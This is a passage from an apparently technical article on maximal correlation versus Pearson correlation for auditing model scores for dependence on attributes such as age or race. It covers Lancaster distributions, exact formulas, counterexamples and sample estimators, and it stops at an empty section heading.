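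A ρ of 0.408 may overstate the problem, because the correlation between the decision and the group is 0.218 at either cutoff, about half of ρ. To reach 0.408, an employer would have to treat people with a score of 2 differently from everyone else, which makes little sense if higher scores are better. In *On the Importance of Asymmetry and Monotonicity Constraints in Maximal Correlation Analysis*, Domanovitz and Erez (2019) propose a compromise for prediction problems. They allow any transformation of the predictor but only increasing transformations of the variable being predicted, with limits on how steep or flat these can be. If the score is the variable being predicted, no increasing transformation in this example gives more than 0.218.

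Another option, from Bénesse and colleagues, is the Cramér–von Mises index, a weighted average of the decision's squared correlation ratio across cutoffs. In this example it is 0.048, the square of 0.218. So an auditor who cares only about cutoffs can still detect the dependence, but gets a smaller number than ρ².

The gap can also occur when there are more than three possible scores. If two groups of equal size have normally distributed scores with the same mean, but one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, then r is 0 and ρ is about 0.40.

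### Unordered categories

If the lender's three equally large age bands, with approval rates of 30%, 60% and 30%, were racial groups instead, maximal correlation would still be 0.289. But r would depend on how the auditor numbers the groups, and so possibly on whether a data file lists them alphabetically. If the group with the 60% approval rate gets the middle number, r is 0. If it gets the first or last number, r is 0.25 in absolute value.

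An auditor can avoid the problem of arbitrary codes by reporting the difference in average score for each pair of groups instead of a single Pearson correlation for race. If any averages differ, at least one of these comparisons will show it. For a yes/no decision, the comparisons capture all the dependence. For a many-valued score, they miss only group differences in other features of the distribution, such as its spread.

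Cramér's V is a common alternative when both variables are unordered. It is √(χ²/(k − 1)), where χ² is the chi-square divergence and k is the smaller number of categories. This is the chi-square lower bound on ρ, so V never exceeds ρ, and the two are equal when either variable has only two values.

Wermuth (2026), in *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*, criticises V and similar coefficients because the sizes of the categories can keep them low. One table gives the numbers of Christians, Jews and Muslims in Germany, Poland and Czechia. Almost all the Muslims and Jews live in Germany, and Wermuth argues that the dependence could hardly be stronger given the totals, yet V is only 0.13. The same objection applies to maximal correlation, which the chi-square bound limits to 0.19 in this table. Wermuth's own measures reach 1 whenever dependence is as strong as the totals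 allow, but they don't measure how much a linear audit misses.

### Continuous attributes and scores

When both variables are continuous, either term can account for the entire gap. In the earlier example, where T = S² and S is uniform on [−1, 1], the gap comes entirely from curvature. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides whether T equals S or −S, so the points form an X. The average score is zero at every value of the attribute, and the average attribute is zero at every score, so r and both correlation ratios are 0. But |T| always equals |S|, so ρ = 1, and the entire gap comes from dependence beyond the average.

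In *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) approximate the optimal transformations with polynomials. They also offer a version that transforms only one variable at a time and keeps the better of the two results. This cuts computing time by nearly two orders of magnitude. That version resembles the larger of the two correlation ratios, and it would return zero on the X. They acknowledge that it leaves out cases where both variables need a non-linear transformation. No such cases arise with two groups or a yes/no decision, because a variable with only two values never needs transforming.

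The scale of the score affects the gap as well. *On the Monotone Measure of Correlation* (2015) notes that the Pearson correlation between two variables can differ drastically from the one between their logarithms. Suppose a bank's model sets credit limits, and age and the logarithm of the limit are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. Then ρ is 0.5 whether the limits are in dollars or in logarithms. In dollars, however, r is 0.38 and η is 0.41, and the terms of the split are:

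| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| r² | 0.145 |
| Curvature | 0.020 |
| Dependence beyond the average | 0.085 |
| ρ² | 0.250 |

Here the dependence beyond the average is easy to uncover. A few very large limits account for much of the variance in dollars, and age explains relatively little of it. If the auditor takes logarithms first, r is 0.5 and the gap disappears.

### When Pearson correlation is already the maximum

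The absolute value of r equals ρ exactly when the standardised S and T are optimal transformations. This holds when there are two groups and a yes/no decision, when the score is a linear function of the attribute, or when the variables are jointly normal.

For a linear measure to be enough, the average score must follow a straight line as age changes, and the average age must follow a straight line as the score changes (unless ρ is zero). Plotting the averages can test this condition, but meeting it does not guarantee that a linear measure is enough. Rényi showed that averaging one optimal transformation at each value of the other variable gives ρ times the other transformation, so if both transformations are linear, the averages must be linear too.

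But straight lines aren't sufficient. Papadatos (2012), in *Some counterexamples concerning maximal correlation and linear regression*, traces the belief that they are to two papers that Sarmanov published in 1958, and lists several later works that repeated it. Counterexamples with r = 0 had been known for a long time, the evenly filled disc among them. Papadatos constructed a family in which r is positive and still smaller than ρ. A small table of the same type has three age bands of equal size and three score levels:

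| Age band | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Oldest | 30% | 20% | 50% |

With the scores coded −1, 0 and 1, the average scores for the three age bands are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, which lie exactly on a line. The table is symmetric, so the average age band at each score also lies on a line, and r = 0.2. Recoding both variables so that the middle category is 0 and the two outer ones are 1 raises the correlation to 0.4, which is ρ.

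Several codings can make the averages linear, and the one in use need not have the highest correlation, a possibility Karl Pearson overlooked in 1906. In this table the singular values are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and r is the smallest, 0.2. An auditor who plotted average score against age would see no curvature but would miss the stronger dependence, which is that middle-aged people mostly get middling scores while the young and the old mostly get high or low ones.

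### Do linear audits systematically understate dependence?

The absolute Pearson correlation |r| can never be greater than the maximal correlation ρ. This follows from the definition and holds for every data set, including those where the two are equal. The inequality allows a gap of 0 or a gap of 1, and is no reason to expect one more than the other. A claim that linear audits usually miss a lot of dependence needs evidence about the scores that real models produce.

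The claim also assumes that ρ is the right measure of dependence. Domanovitz and Erez write that the correlation ratio "equals zero too easily" and maximal correlation "equals one too easily". Two large numbers that share only their last binary digit have ρ = 1, although they are unrelated for most purposes. If an audit of prices found this kind of dependence, few people would say that a Pearson correlation near zero understated the problem.

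Giuliani and Lombardi provide some evidence of the gap's size from three benchmark data sets. They computed their polynomial version of maximal correlation for income and child poverty, for the share of white residents and violent crime, and for age and income. With polynomials of degree 1, the estimate equals |r|. It increased until about degree 3, and higher degrees added little or nothing. So r understated the dependence in these data, and fairly simple curves accounted for most of the difference. But none of these relationships involves a model's score. Giuliani and Lombardi also prove that raising the degree can never lower the estimate, so in a finite sample some increase would be likely even if the true relationship were perfectly linear.

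## Lancaster distributions, where maximal correlation has a formula

Giuliani and Lombardi approximated maximal correlation by searching over combinations of powers up to a chosen degree. For Lancaster distributions, a class of joint distributions, an auditor who knows the distribution can skip the search and compare one number per degree. The class is named after H. O. Lancaster, who wrote about it from the 1950s. It includes the bivariate normal and some distributions in which Pearson correlation misses nearly all the dependence.

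### Orthonormal polynomials

The powers S, S², S³ and so on are awkward building blocks for a transformation because they can be strongly correlated with each other. If S is uniform on [0, 1], for example, S and S² have a correlation of 0.97. Orthonormal polynomials avoid this problem. The first, φ₁(S), is S standardised. The second, φ₂(S), is S² minus its best linear prediction from S, standardised. The third, φ₃(S), is S³ minus its best quadratic prediction from S, standardised, and so on. Each φ_n has degree n, mean 0 and variance 1, and is uncorrelated with all the others.

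For S uniform on [−1, 1], the first three are

φ₁ = √3 S, φ₂ = (√5/2)(3S² − 1), φ₃ = (√7/2)(5S³ − 3S).

In two earlier examples, the score T = S² is φ₂(S) after a shift and a change of scale, and Rényi's curve 5S³ − 3S is a multiple of φ₃(S). Both have zero Pearson correlation with S because φ₂ and φ₃ are uncorrelated with φ₁.

The polynomials depend on the distribution. For a standard normal variable they are the Hermite polynomials, which begin S, (S² − 1)/√2 and (S³ − 3S)/√6. A variable with k possible values has only k − 1 polynomials, so a yes/no variable has only φ₁.

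Unless a variable's tails are very heavy, sums of these polynomials can approximate any finite-variance function of it arbitrarily closely. This always works for bounded variables such as age. An auditor can therefore write any such function with mean 0 as f = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …, and its variance is a₁² + a₂² + ….

### The diagonal expansion

Write ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on for the orthonormal polynomials of the score T. In general any φ_m can be correlated with any ψ_n, which makes an infinite grid of correlations. In a Lancaster distribution only the diagonal of the grid can be non-zero, so φ₂ may be correlated with ψ₂ but not with ψ₁ or ψ₃. Call the diagonal entries

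ρ_n = E[φ_n(S) ψ_n(T)],

and keep ρ without a subscript for the maximal correlation. Since φ₁ and ψ₁ are just the standardised variables, ρ₁ is the Pearson correlation r.

If q stands for a probability density, the joint density is then

q(s, t) = q(s) q(t) [1 + ρ₁φ₁(s)ψ₁(t) + ρ₂φ₂(s)ψ₂(t) + …].

This has the same form as the formula that rebuilds a finite table from its singular values. *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* (2008) reports Koudou's result that every joint distribution has a diagonal form for some choice of orthonormal functions. The Lancaster class is special because these functions are polynomials, paired by degree.

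### The theorem

Papadatos and Xifara (2012), in *A Simple Method for Obtaining the Maximal Correlation Coefficient and Related Characterizations*, found a way to get ρ without working out the polynomials at all. Suppose that for every n

- E[Sⁿ | T] = A_n Tⁿ + lower powers of T,
- E[Tⁿ | S] = B_n Sⁿ + lower powers of S.

Suppose also that all the moments are finite and that polynomials can approximate every finite-variance function. Then S and T have a Lancaster distribution, and

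ρ = sup √(A_n B_n),

where the supremum runs over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If one of the variables has only k values, n stops at k − 1.

The proof has three steps.

1. Take k smaller than n. The average of ψ_k(T) at each value of S is a polynomial in S of degree at most k, and φ_n is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below n. So φ_n and ψ_k are uncorrelated. Swapping S and T deals with k larger than n.
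2. Let u_n be the coefficient of sⁿ in φ_n, and v_n the coefficient of tⁿ in ψ_n. The average of φ_n(S) given T begins with u_n A_n Tⁿ, which equals (u_n A_n / v_n) ψ_n(T) plus lower powers. The lower powers are uncorrelated with ψ_n, so ρ_n = u_n A_n / v_n. The same argument from the other side gives ρ_n = v_n B_n / u_n. Multiplying the two gives ρ_n² = A_n B_n.
3. Write f = Σ a_n φ_n and g = Σ b_n ψ_n, with Σ a_n² = Σ b_n² = 1. Because the grid is diagonal,

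E[f(S) g(T)] = Σ ρ_n a_n b_n ≤ sup |ρ_n| × Σ |a_n b_n| ≤ sup |ρ_n|.

The last inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. Choosing f = φ_n and g = ψ_n or −ψ_n gives a correlation of |ρ_n|, so no smaller bound holds.

If one |ρ_n| is larger than all the others, φ_n and ψ_n are the only optimal transformations, up to sign. Their degree then gives the general shape of the dependence, which is a straight line for n = 1 and a parabola for n = 2.

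We can check the formula on the earlier table with three age bands and three score levels. With both variables coded −1, 0 and 1, the average score in band S is 0.2S, so B₁ = 0.2. The average squared score is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 across the bands, which is 0.4 + 0.4S², so B₂ = 0.4. The table is symmetric, so A₁ = B₁ and A₂ = B₂. The maximal correlation is therefore the larger of 0.2 and 0.4, which matches the 0.4 found before.

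*On positivity of orthogonal series and its applications in probability* (2020) shows that, conversely, every Lancaster distribution satisfies the polynomial condition when moments determine the distributions of S and T. In that case, the condition can also be used to show that a distribution is not a Lancaster distribution.

### The normal distribution, a triangle and a disc

If S and T are standardised and jointly normal, then T = rS + √(1 − r²) Z, where Z is standard normal and independent of S. Raising this to the power n gives rⁿSⁿ plus lower powers of S, and the same holds with S and T swapped, so ρ_n = rⁿ. These powers never grow in absolute value as n increases, so ρ = |r|, which is Gebelein's result. With r = 0.5, linear functions of S and T have a correlation of 0.5, while φ₂ and ψ₂ have a correlation of only 0.25. Dueck, Edelmann and Richards (2016), in *Distance Correlation Coefficients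 for Lancaster Distributions*, note that the density expansion for this case is Mehler's classical formula.

The smaller and larger of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, S and T, give an example that isn't normal. The pair (S, T) is spread evenly over a triangle, so S is uniform between 0 and T given T, and T is uniform between S and 1 given S. Therefore E[Sⁿ | T] = Tⁿ/(n + 1) and E[Tⁿ | S] = (1 + S + … + Sⁿ)/(n + 1). Both leading coefficients are 1/(n + 1), so ρ_n = 1/(n + 1). The largest is ρ₁ = 1/2, so maximal correlation again equals Pearson correlation.

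Now spread the points evenly over a disc of radius 1. Given T, S is uniform between −√(1 − T²) and √(1 − T²). Its odd powers average to zero. For even n,

E[Sⁿ | T] = (1 − T²)^(n/2) / (n + 1),

whose leading coefficient is 1/(n + 1), with a plus or minus sign. The disc looks the same from either axis, so |ρ_n| = 1/(n + 1) for even n and 0 for odd n. The largest value is |ρ₂| = 1/3.

| Distribution | \|ρ₁\| | \|ρ₂\| | \|ρ₃\| | \|ρ₄\| | ρ |
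|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, r = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.500 |
| Triangle | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Disc | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.333 |

The disc has the same even coefficients as the triangle, but its symmetry wipes out the odd ones, ρ₁ among them.

Holzmann and Klar (2024) give the disc's maximal correlation as 0.3 in *Lancaster correlation*. The exact value is 1/3, which agrees with their estimates of 0.334 and 0.335 from 10,000 simulated points. One can also check it from the squares, since Cov(S², T²) = 1/24 − 1/16 = −1/48 and both variances are 1/16, which gives a correlation of −1/3.

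Stretching the disc into a tilted ellipse makes r positive. Scale both variables to run from −1 to 1. Given T, S is now uniform on an interval centred at rT, with half-width √((1 − r²)(1 − T²)). Therefore

E[S² | T] = r²T² + (1 − r²)(1 − T²)/3,

and the leading coefficient is (4r² − 1)/3. For r between 0 and 1/4, this is larger in absolute value than r, so ρ = (1 − 4r²)/3. From r = 1/4 upwards, ρ = r. An ellipse with r = 0.1 has ρ = 0.32, so a linear audit would report less than a third of the maximal correlation.

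At r = 1/4 the optimal transformations switch abruptly from parabolas to straight lines, as Buja and Kass (1985) pointed out in *Some Observations on ACE Methodology*. The maximal correlation barely changes, from 0.257 at r = 0.24 to 0.260 at r = 0.26, and scatter plots of the two cases would look almost identical. Buja and Kass warn against reading much into the parabolas and suggest looking at several of the largest coefficients and their transformations, not just the top one. An auditor who finds a U-shaped optimal transformation should check whether a straight line gives nearly as high a correlation.

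### Normal margins

Suppose S and T are each standard normal, but not necessarily jointly normal. Not every sequence ρ₁, ρ₂, … is possible, because the density must never be negative. Sarmanov and Bratoeva (1967), in *The probability properties of bilinear expansions in Hermite polynomiels*, found exactly which sequences work. There must be a random variable V between −1 and 1 such that

ρ_n = E[Vⁿ] for every n.

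(V has to stay strictly inside that range if the chi-square divergence is to be finite.)

In *Lancaster distributions and Markov chains*, Griffiths (2014) describes every Lancaster distribution with normal margins as a mixture of bivariate normals. Each person has a value of V, and among people with the same value, S and T are jointly normal with correlation V.

The formula for ρ follows quickly. The Pearson correlation is E[V], and ρ₂ is E[V²]. Since |V| is at most 1, no later moment can be larger in absolute value than E[V²]. That leaves two candidates:

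ρ = max(|E[V]|, E[V²]) = max(|corr(S, T)|, corr(S², T²)).

The squares appear because φ₂ is S² shifted and rescaled. So within this class, an auditor can compute the maximal correlation from the Pearson correlation in the linear audit and the Pearson correlation between the squares of the standardised variables. Holzmann and Klar base their Lancaster correlation, a measure of dependence that is simple to estimate from samples, on this formula. Outside the class, the formula gives only a lower bound on ρ, because other transformations of the variables may be more strongly correlated.

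### A score that rises with age for some people and falls for others

A hypothetical hiring model scores applicants for two kinds of job. The correlation between age and score is −c for the first kind, where older applicants tend to get lower scores, and +c for the second. A share p of applicants apply for the first kind. Within each kind, age and score are jointly normal, and their means and variances are the same for both kinds. The auditor's data doesn't record which kind of job each person applied for.

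In this mixture V is −c for a share p of people and c for the rest, so

r = (1 − 2p)c and ρ₂ = c².

With c = 1/2:

| Share with correlation −1/2 | Pearson correlation | Correlation of squares | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Dueck and colleagues use the half-and-half case as an example of dependence with zero Pearson correlation. Spearman's rank correlation is zero there too, because reversing the sign of every score leaves the distribution unchanged.

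What remains visible in the pooled data is a difference in spread. For any V, the variance of the score at a given standardised age S is

1 − E[V²] + Var(V) S².

In the half-and-half case, this is 0.75 for applicants of average age and 1.75 for those two standard deviations older or younger. Applicants far from the average age get more very high and very low scores.

The linear audit misses nothing in this example when 1 − 2p is at least c. If c = 1/2, ρ exceeds r only if the pattern with the negative correlation covers more than a quarter of applicants. If c = 0.2, it has to cover more than 40%, and even then ρ exceeds r by at most 0.04. So a large miss of this kind requires strong relationships that run in opposite directions and nearly balance. To get ρ = 0.5 with r = 0, the correlations in the two halves would have to be about −0.71 and 0.71.

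Maximal correlation also understates the dependence here. Within each kind of job the absolute correlation is 1/2, twice the pooled ρ, because ρ is computed from functions of age and score alone, without the missing job column. An auditor who obtained that column could learn more from an ordinary Pearson correlation for each kind of job than from any transformation of the pooled data.

### Does membership of the class limit the gap?

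With normal margins, it doesn't. Pick any Pearson correlation r ≥ 0 and any larger maximal correlation ρ below 1. Set

c = √ρ and p = (1 − r/√ρ)/2.

The mixture then has Pearson correlation (1 − 2p)c = r, and the squares of its two variables have correlation c² = ρ. Since ρ is the larger of the two, it is the maximal correlation. (A negative r requires reversing the sign of the score.) For r = 0.05 and ρ = 0.8, c = 0.894 and p = 0.472. Even if an auditor knows that both columns are normal, that the average score is a straight-line function of age and that the joint distribution is Lancaster, a Pearson correlation of 0.05 gives no upper bound below 1 on ρ.

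For some other margins, ρ always equals r. Griffiths reports that when S and T have the same gamma, Poisson or negative binomial distribution, V must lie between 0 and 1. The moments of such a V never increase with n, so ρ₁ is always the largest coefficient. Dueck and colleagues give the condition for two gamma distributions with different shapes, and the coefficients never increase in that case either.

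An actuary who models claim costs as gamma and claim counts as Poisson can take reassurance from this only if the joint distribution is Lancaster, which gamma margins don't guarantee. For example, each variable in the half-and-half mixture with c = 1/2 can be transformed by a strictly increasing function to have an exponential distribution, a special case of the gamma. This one-to-one recoding leaves ρ at 1/4. A linear function of the original variable explains 82% of the variance of the transformed one, but that part contributes nothing to r because ρ₁ = 0. The remaining 18% contributes at most a quarter of 0.18, so r is below 0.05.

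### What the class leaves out

For n = 1, the polynomial condition requires the average score to be a straight-line function of the attribute, and the average attribute to be a straight-line function of the score. Insurer B's U-shaped premium fails this condition, as do T = S², whose average given S is quadratic, and the lender that approves 30%, 60% and 30% of its three age bands. In the earlier split of ρ², the curvature term is therefore zero for every Lancaster distribution, and any gap comes from dependence beyond the average. An auditor can't use the formulas to work out how much a linear measure misses when average scores are higher or lower for the middle-aged than for both the young and the old.

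As the earlier table of age bands and score levels showed, r can differ from ρ even when the averages follow a straight line. Papadatos gives a general recipe for building such counterexamples with bounded variables. Any coefficients small enough to keep the bracket in the density formula from falling below zero give a valid joint distribution, and ρ₁ need not be the largest. For example, if S and T are both uniform on [−1, 1], the product φ₁ψ₁ is at most 3 in absolute value, and φ₂ψ₂ is at most 5. Setting ρ₁ = 0.05, ρ₂ = 0.17 and the rest to zero keeps the bracket nonnegative, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.17 × 5 = 1. The average score then follows an exact straight line, but r is 0.05 and ρ is 0.17.

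With two groups, S has only one non-constant orthonormal polynomial, so the expansion stops after ρ₁ and every member of the class has ρ = |r|. Any case where a difference in means misses some dependence is therefore outside the class. The earlier example of two groups with equal averages and different spreads is outside because the share of people from group B was 2/3, 1/4 and 2/3 at the three scores, and in the class that share must be a linear function of the score.

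Letac (2008), in *Comment*, notes that if one variable is bounded and the other unbounded, the only Lancaster distribution is independence. For a yes/no decision and an unbounded attribute, the approval rate would have to be a straight-line function of the attribute. A sloping line would eventually leave the interval from 0 to 1, so the line has to be flat. The same argument works for every power of a bounded score. An auditor who models log-odds as normal and age as running from 18 to 100 is therefore not using a Lancaster distribution, unless the two are independent. Letac adds that independence is also the only Lancaster distribution when one variable ranges over the whole number line and the other over half of it.

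In most audits both variables are bounded, as with ages and predicted probabilities. Letac calls this case the richest and the most challenging for future research. Letac knew of no attempt to fully describe the possible sequences for two bounded distributions with different shapes.

### Extending the class by recoding

Because of the restriction to polynomials, whether a pair is Lancaster depends on the scale used for each variable. In the earlier credit-limit example, age and the logarithm of the limit were jointly normal, so they are a Lancaster pair. Age and the limit in dollars are not, because average age is a linear function of the logarithm of the limit and therefore not of the limit itself.

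In *Lancaster copulas*, Koudou, Ngounou Bakam and Pommeret (2026) remove this dependence on units for continuous variables. A copula is the joint distribution of the variables after each is replaced by its rank, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. Increasing recodings don't change ranks, so they don't change the copula. Koudou and colleagues define a generalised Lancaster distribution as the result of applying increasing recodings to a Lancaster distribution. Its density has the same diagonal form and the same ρ_n, with recoded polynomials in place of the originals. Since recoding doesn't change maximal correlation either, the formula ρ = sup |ρ_n| still holds. But ρ₁ is now the correlation between the variables before recoding, so the auditor has to find their original scale, which is logarithmic for the credit limits.

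The extension doesn't cover a price that falls and then rises with age, because an increasing recoding can turn a straight line into a curve that always rises but not into a U-shape.

Koudou and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the coefficients, Lancaster distributions have no tail dependence. For example, among people in the top 1% for age, the share who are also in the top 1% for the score shrinks to zero as the 1% cutoff is made smaller. They conclude that the class suits weak or moderate dependence and cannot capture extremes that occur together. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because it requires the copula's density to be bounded, and a correlated normal copula has no tail dependence even though its density is unbounded. Still, the class would poorly describe a model that gave most of its very highest risk scores to the very oldest applicants.

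In their numerical examples, the first five or six terms of the expansion were enough. For a normal copula with r = 0.5, the density from five terms looked almost the same as the density from a hundred, whereas a single term gave a crude approximation that could be negative. They suggest that one could test whether data fit the class, but they don't provide a test.

### Formulas outside the polynomial method

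A few other distributions have exact formulas, mostly because the two variables share components. If S and T are both sums of independent, identically distributed items, and some items appear in both sums, then

ρ = (number of shared items) / √(items in S × items in T).

Papadatos and Xifara credit this result to Dembo and colleagues, with later extensions by others. It holds for any distribution of the items. If a neighbourhood deprivation index and a credit score each add up eight such items, with four in common, ρ is 4/8, or 0.5. The Pearson correlation is also 0.5 if the items have finite variance, so a linear audit captures the full maximal correlation.

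Chang and Chen (2025), in *The maximal correlation coefficient associated with the minimum*, show that the same formula gives ρ when S and T are the smallest of their items instead of the sums, provided the items are continuous. In this case, Pearson correlation can be lower than ρ. Suppose a borrower has two loans. Each loan can be ended by its own shock or by a common shock that ends both, and the three shocks have independent, exponentially distributed waiting times. The lifetimes of the loans then follow the Marshall–Olkin distribution, for which Bücher and Staud (2024), in *On the maximal correlation coefficient for the bivariate Marshall Olkin distribution*, proved a formula for ρ that others had conjectured in 2016. If the three shocks have equal rates, r is 1/3 and ρ is 1/2. Recoding each lifetime as a yes/no variable that separates the very earliest defaults from all the rest can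 bring the Pearson correlation as close to 1/2 as one likes.

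## Estimating maximal correlation from an audit sample

The exact calculations use known probabilities, but an auditor has only a sample, in which unrestricted functions can almost always be chosen to correlate perfectly. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants all have different credit scores, and the scores are independent of age. If g maps each score to the age of the applicant who received it, g matches age exactly, so the sample maximal correlation is 1, although the true value is 0.

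Recording age in whole years doesn't help, because only one of the two columns has to be free of repeated values. Giuliani (2025) points out in *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning* that any model that can pass exactly through the data points gives the same result, whether it uses steps, splines or polynomials. Repeated values in both columns may not help either. If one applicant is the only 83-year-old and the only person with a score of 412, a function that picks out that age and a function that picks out that score agree for all 1,000 people.

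Every usable estimator restricts the functions it searches. The estimate misses real dependence if the restriction is too tight and picks up chance patterns in the sample if the restriction is too loose.

### Binning

The simplest restriction makes the functions constant within bins:

1. Cut the ages at their deciles, so that each of ten bins holds a tenth of the applicants. Do the same for the scores.
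2. Count the applicants in each of the 100 cells and divide by the sample size.
3. Form the matrix Q from these shares and take its second-largest singular value.

*Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) mentions this kind of discretisation as a way to extend the singular-value formula to continuous variables.

Banding can never raise the true maximal correlation, but it can lower it, even to zero. If T = S² with S uniform on [−1, 1], cutting S at its median leaves only its sign, which is independent of T. Two bins therefore give a maximal correlation of 0, although the true value ρ is 1. Ten bins for each variable would recover the full value.

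### The estimate when there is no dependence

Sampling noise pushes a binned estimate upwards. Suppose the ages and scores of 1,000 applicants are independent, so the true maximal correlation is 0, and are binned in a 10 by 10 table. Each entry of Q differs from its expected value by an error with a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032. Removing the constant functions takes away one dimension on each side, which leaves the equivalent of a 9 by 9 matrix of independent normal errors. The estimate is the largest singular value of that matrix. This would average about 5.3 if the entries were standard normal, so the estimate averages 5.3 × 0.032, or about 0.17. Roughly one sample in twenty gives an estimate above 0.20.

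When the data are independent, a Pearson correlation from the same 1,000 people varies around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Independent data would typically produce both r = 0.02 and a binned maximal correlation of 0.18, so these values don't show that the linear audit missed most of the dependence.

The same reasoning gives the average for other restrictions, again with 1,000 independent pairs:

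| Estimator | Average under independence |
|---|---|
| Absolute Pearson correlation | 0.03 |
| Lancaster correlation | 0.04 |
| Polynomials up to degree 3 in both variables | 0.08 |
| 5 by 5 table | 0.10 |
| Polynomials up to degree 5 in both variables | 0.12 |
| 10 by 10 table | 0.17 |
| Unrestricted functions | 1 |

These averages (except the last) shrink with the square root of the sample size. For a 10 by 10 table, it takes more than 11,000 people to bring the average below 0.05. Subtracting the average isn't a valid correction, because the bias is smaller when there is real dependence. If one pair of functions has a true correlation of 0.3 and there is no other dependence, the 10 by 10 estimate from 1,000 people is roughly 0.33.

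### Alternating conditional expectations

Breiman and Friedman's 1985 alternating conditional expectations (ACE) algorithm uses the same alternating calculation but smooths the averages. To update f at age 40, it averages g over applicants aged about 40, not just those exactly 40. The smoothing limits how sharply the functions can bend.

ACE can stop at the wrong pair of functions. Holzmann and Klar drew 10,000 points from the earlier hiring mixture in which a third of applicants have the negative correlation. For that mixture, r is 1/6 and ρ is 0.25, the correlation between the squares of the two variables. ACE returned 0.155, almost exactly the sample's Pearson correlation of 0.154.

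This probably happens because ACE normally starts from the score itself. In this mixture, the average score is a linear function of age, and the average age is a linear function of score, so in the whole population every round would return the same straight lines. Sampling noise adds a small squared component, which grows by a factor of 2.25 relative to the linear one in each full round, but the algorithm can stop before the squared component dominates. An auditor can guard against this by running ACE from several starting functions, including a U-shaped one.

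### Random sine waves

The randomized dependence coefficient, which Lopez-Paz, Hennig and Schölkopf proposed in 2013, restricts the functions to weighted sums of sine waves. It replaces ages and scores with their ranks, then applies sine functions with randomly chosen parameters to the ranks. A standard method called canonical correlation analysis then finds the weights that make the two sums, one for age and one for score, as correlated as possible.

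The method is fast, but two runs on the same data can give different answers. Giuliani ran it with 30 random seeds and found constant small fluctuations and a few irregular peaks. To get the same number from the same file, a regulator and a company have to agree on the seed and the number of sine waves. Using more waves raises the average estimate when the variables are independent.

### Kernel densities and the chi-square ceiling

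*Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) proposes a training penalty that handles attributes such as age without dividing them into groups. The penalty is an upper bound on maximal correlation, computable on the small batches of data that neural networks train on.

The method places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up to get a smooth estimate of the joint density. It then calculates the chi-square divergence from this density. The divergence is never less than ρ², so driving it to zero also drives ρ to zero. Evaluating the density on a grid and taking the second singular value gives an estimate of ρ itself.

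The ceiling gets looser as the dependence gets stronger. For jointly normal variables with correlation r, the squared coefficients r², r⁴, r⁶ and so on add up to r²/(1 − r²), and the ceiling is the square root of this sum. At r = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.1005, which is almost exact. At r = 0.5 it is 0.58, and at r = 0.9 it is 2.06, which is useless as a bound because a correlation can't exceed 1.

The width of the bell curves also matters, because wide curves blur the dependence and very narrow ones give each data point its own bin. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* that the standard rule Mary and colleagues used to set the width of their Gaussian curves may not suit every data set. In Giuliani's tests, the kernel estimate was consistently too low, even on data without noise. The kernel method also doesn't produce transformations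 that an auditor could plot.

### Paired neural networks

Grari and colleagues let two neural networks play the parts of f and g. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of people, and pass their attributes through one network and their scores through the other.
2. Standardise each network's outputs using the batch's own mean and standard deviation.
3. Average the products of the two outputs, which gives the correlation on that batch.
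4. Adjust both networks to raise that average.

Grari and colleagues tested this on 500 simulated pairs from each of four patterns in which r is 0 and ρ is 1. Without noise, the networks recovered a correlation of 1 every time, while the kernel and sine-wave estimators did poorly on two patterns, the discontinuous one and the rapidly oscillating one. With noise, the networks gave the highest estimate throughout. Grari and colleagues took the highest estimate to be the closest to the truth, because searching a restricted set of functions can't produce a correlation above the maximum possible on the data.

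The networks' estimate can't exceed the maximal correlation of the sample, but it can exceed the true value. For continuous data, the sample's maximal correlation is 1 whatever the true value is, so a high estimate on noisy data may mean that the networks found real dependence or that they fitted the noise.

### Polynomials, and a comparison on fresh data

Giuliani and Lombardi restrict f and g to polynomials and let the user choose the degrees. They calculate the powers of each variable, centre them, and choose the weights that minimise the squared distance between the two weighted sums, with the variance of one sum fixed at 1. They prove that this gives the same answer as maximising the correlation. Once the degrees are fixed, the result doesn't depend on any random choice, and the auditor can read the shape of the dependence from the weights. For example, a large weight on the squared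 term suggests a U-shape or an arch.

To compare the estimators, Giuliani generated about 1,000 points from each of 11 known relationships, at 16 noise levels and with 10 draws of the noise. The benchmark was the Pearson correlation after transforming the variables to match the known relationship. With degree 5 on both sides, the polynomials came close to the benchmark for every relationship but one, where Giuliani and Lombardi thought the degree was probably too low. The random sine waves did about as well on average but varied more between runs. The neural networks varied a lot between runs and were the slowest method.

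On noisy data from a circle, the networks' estimates were higher than the benchmark. This could be overfitting, or the best transformations for noisy data could differ from those for the clean circle. To check, Giuliani applied the fitted functions, without further training, to nine new data sets from the same relationship. The networks' advantage on the circle disappeared, and all the methods gave similar results. Plots of the networks' functions showed erratic jumps in places, whereas the polynomials were unstable mostly at the edges. On one other relationship, the networks kept part of their lead on new data, so their flexibility sometimes captured real dependence.

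An auditor still has to choose the degree. Giuliani suggests raising it until the estimate stops improving noticeably. A higher degree can never lower the estimate on the same data, so checking for improvement on new data is safer.

### Correlating ranks after the transformation

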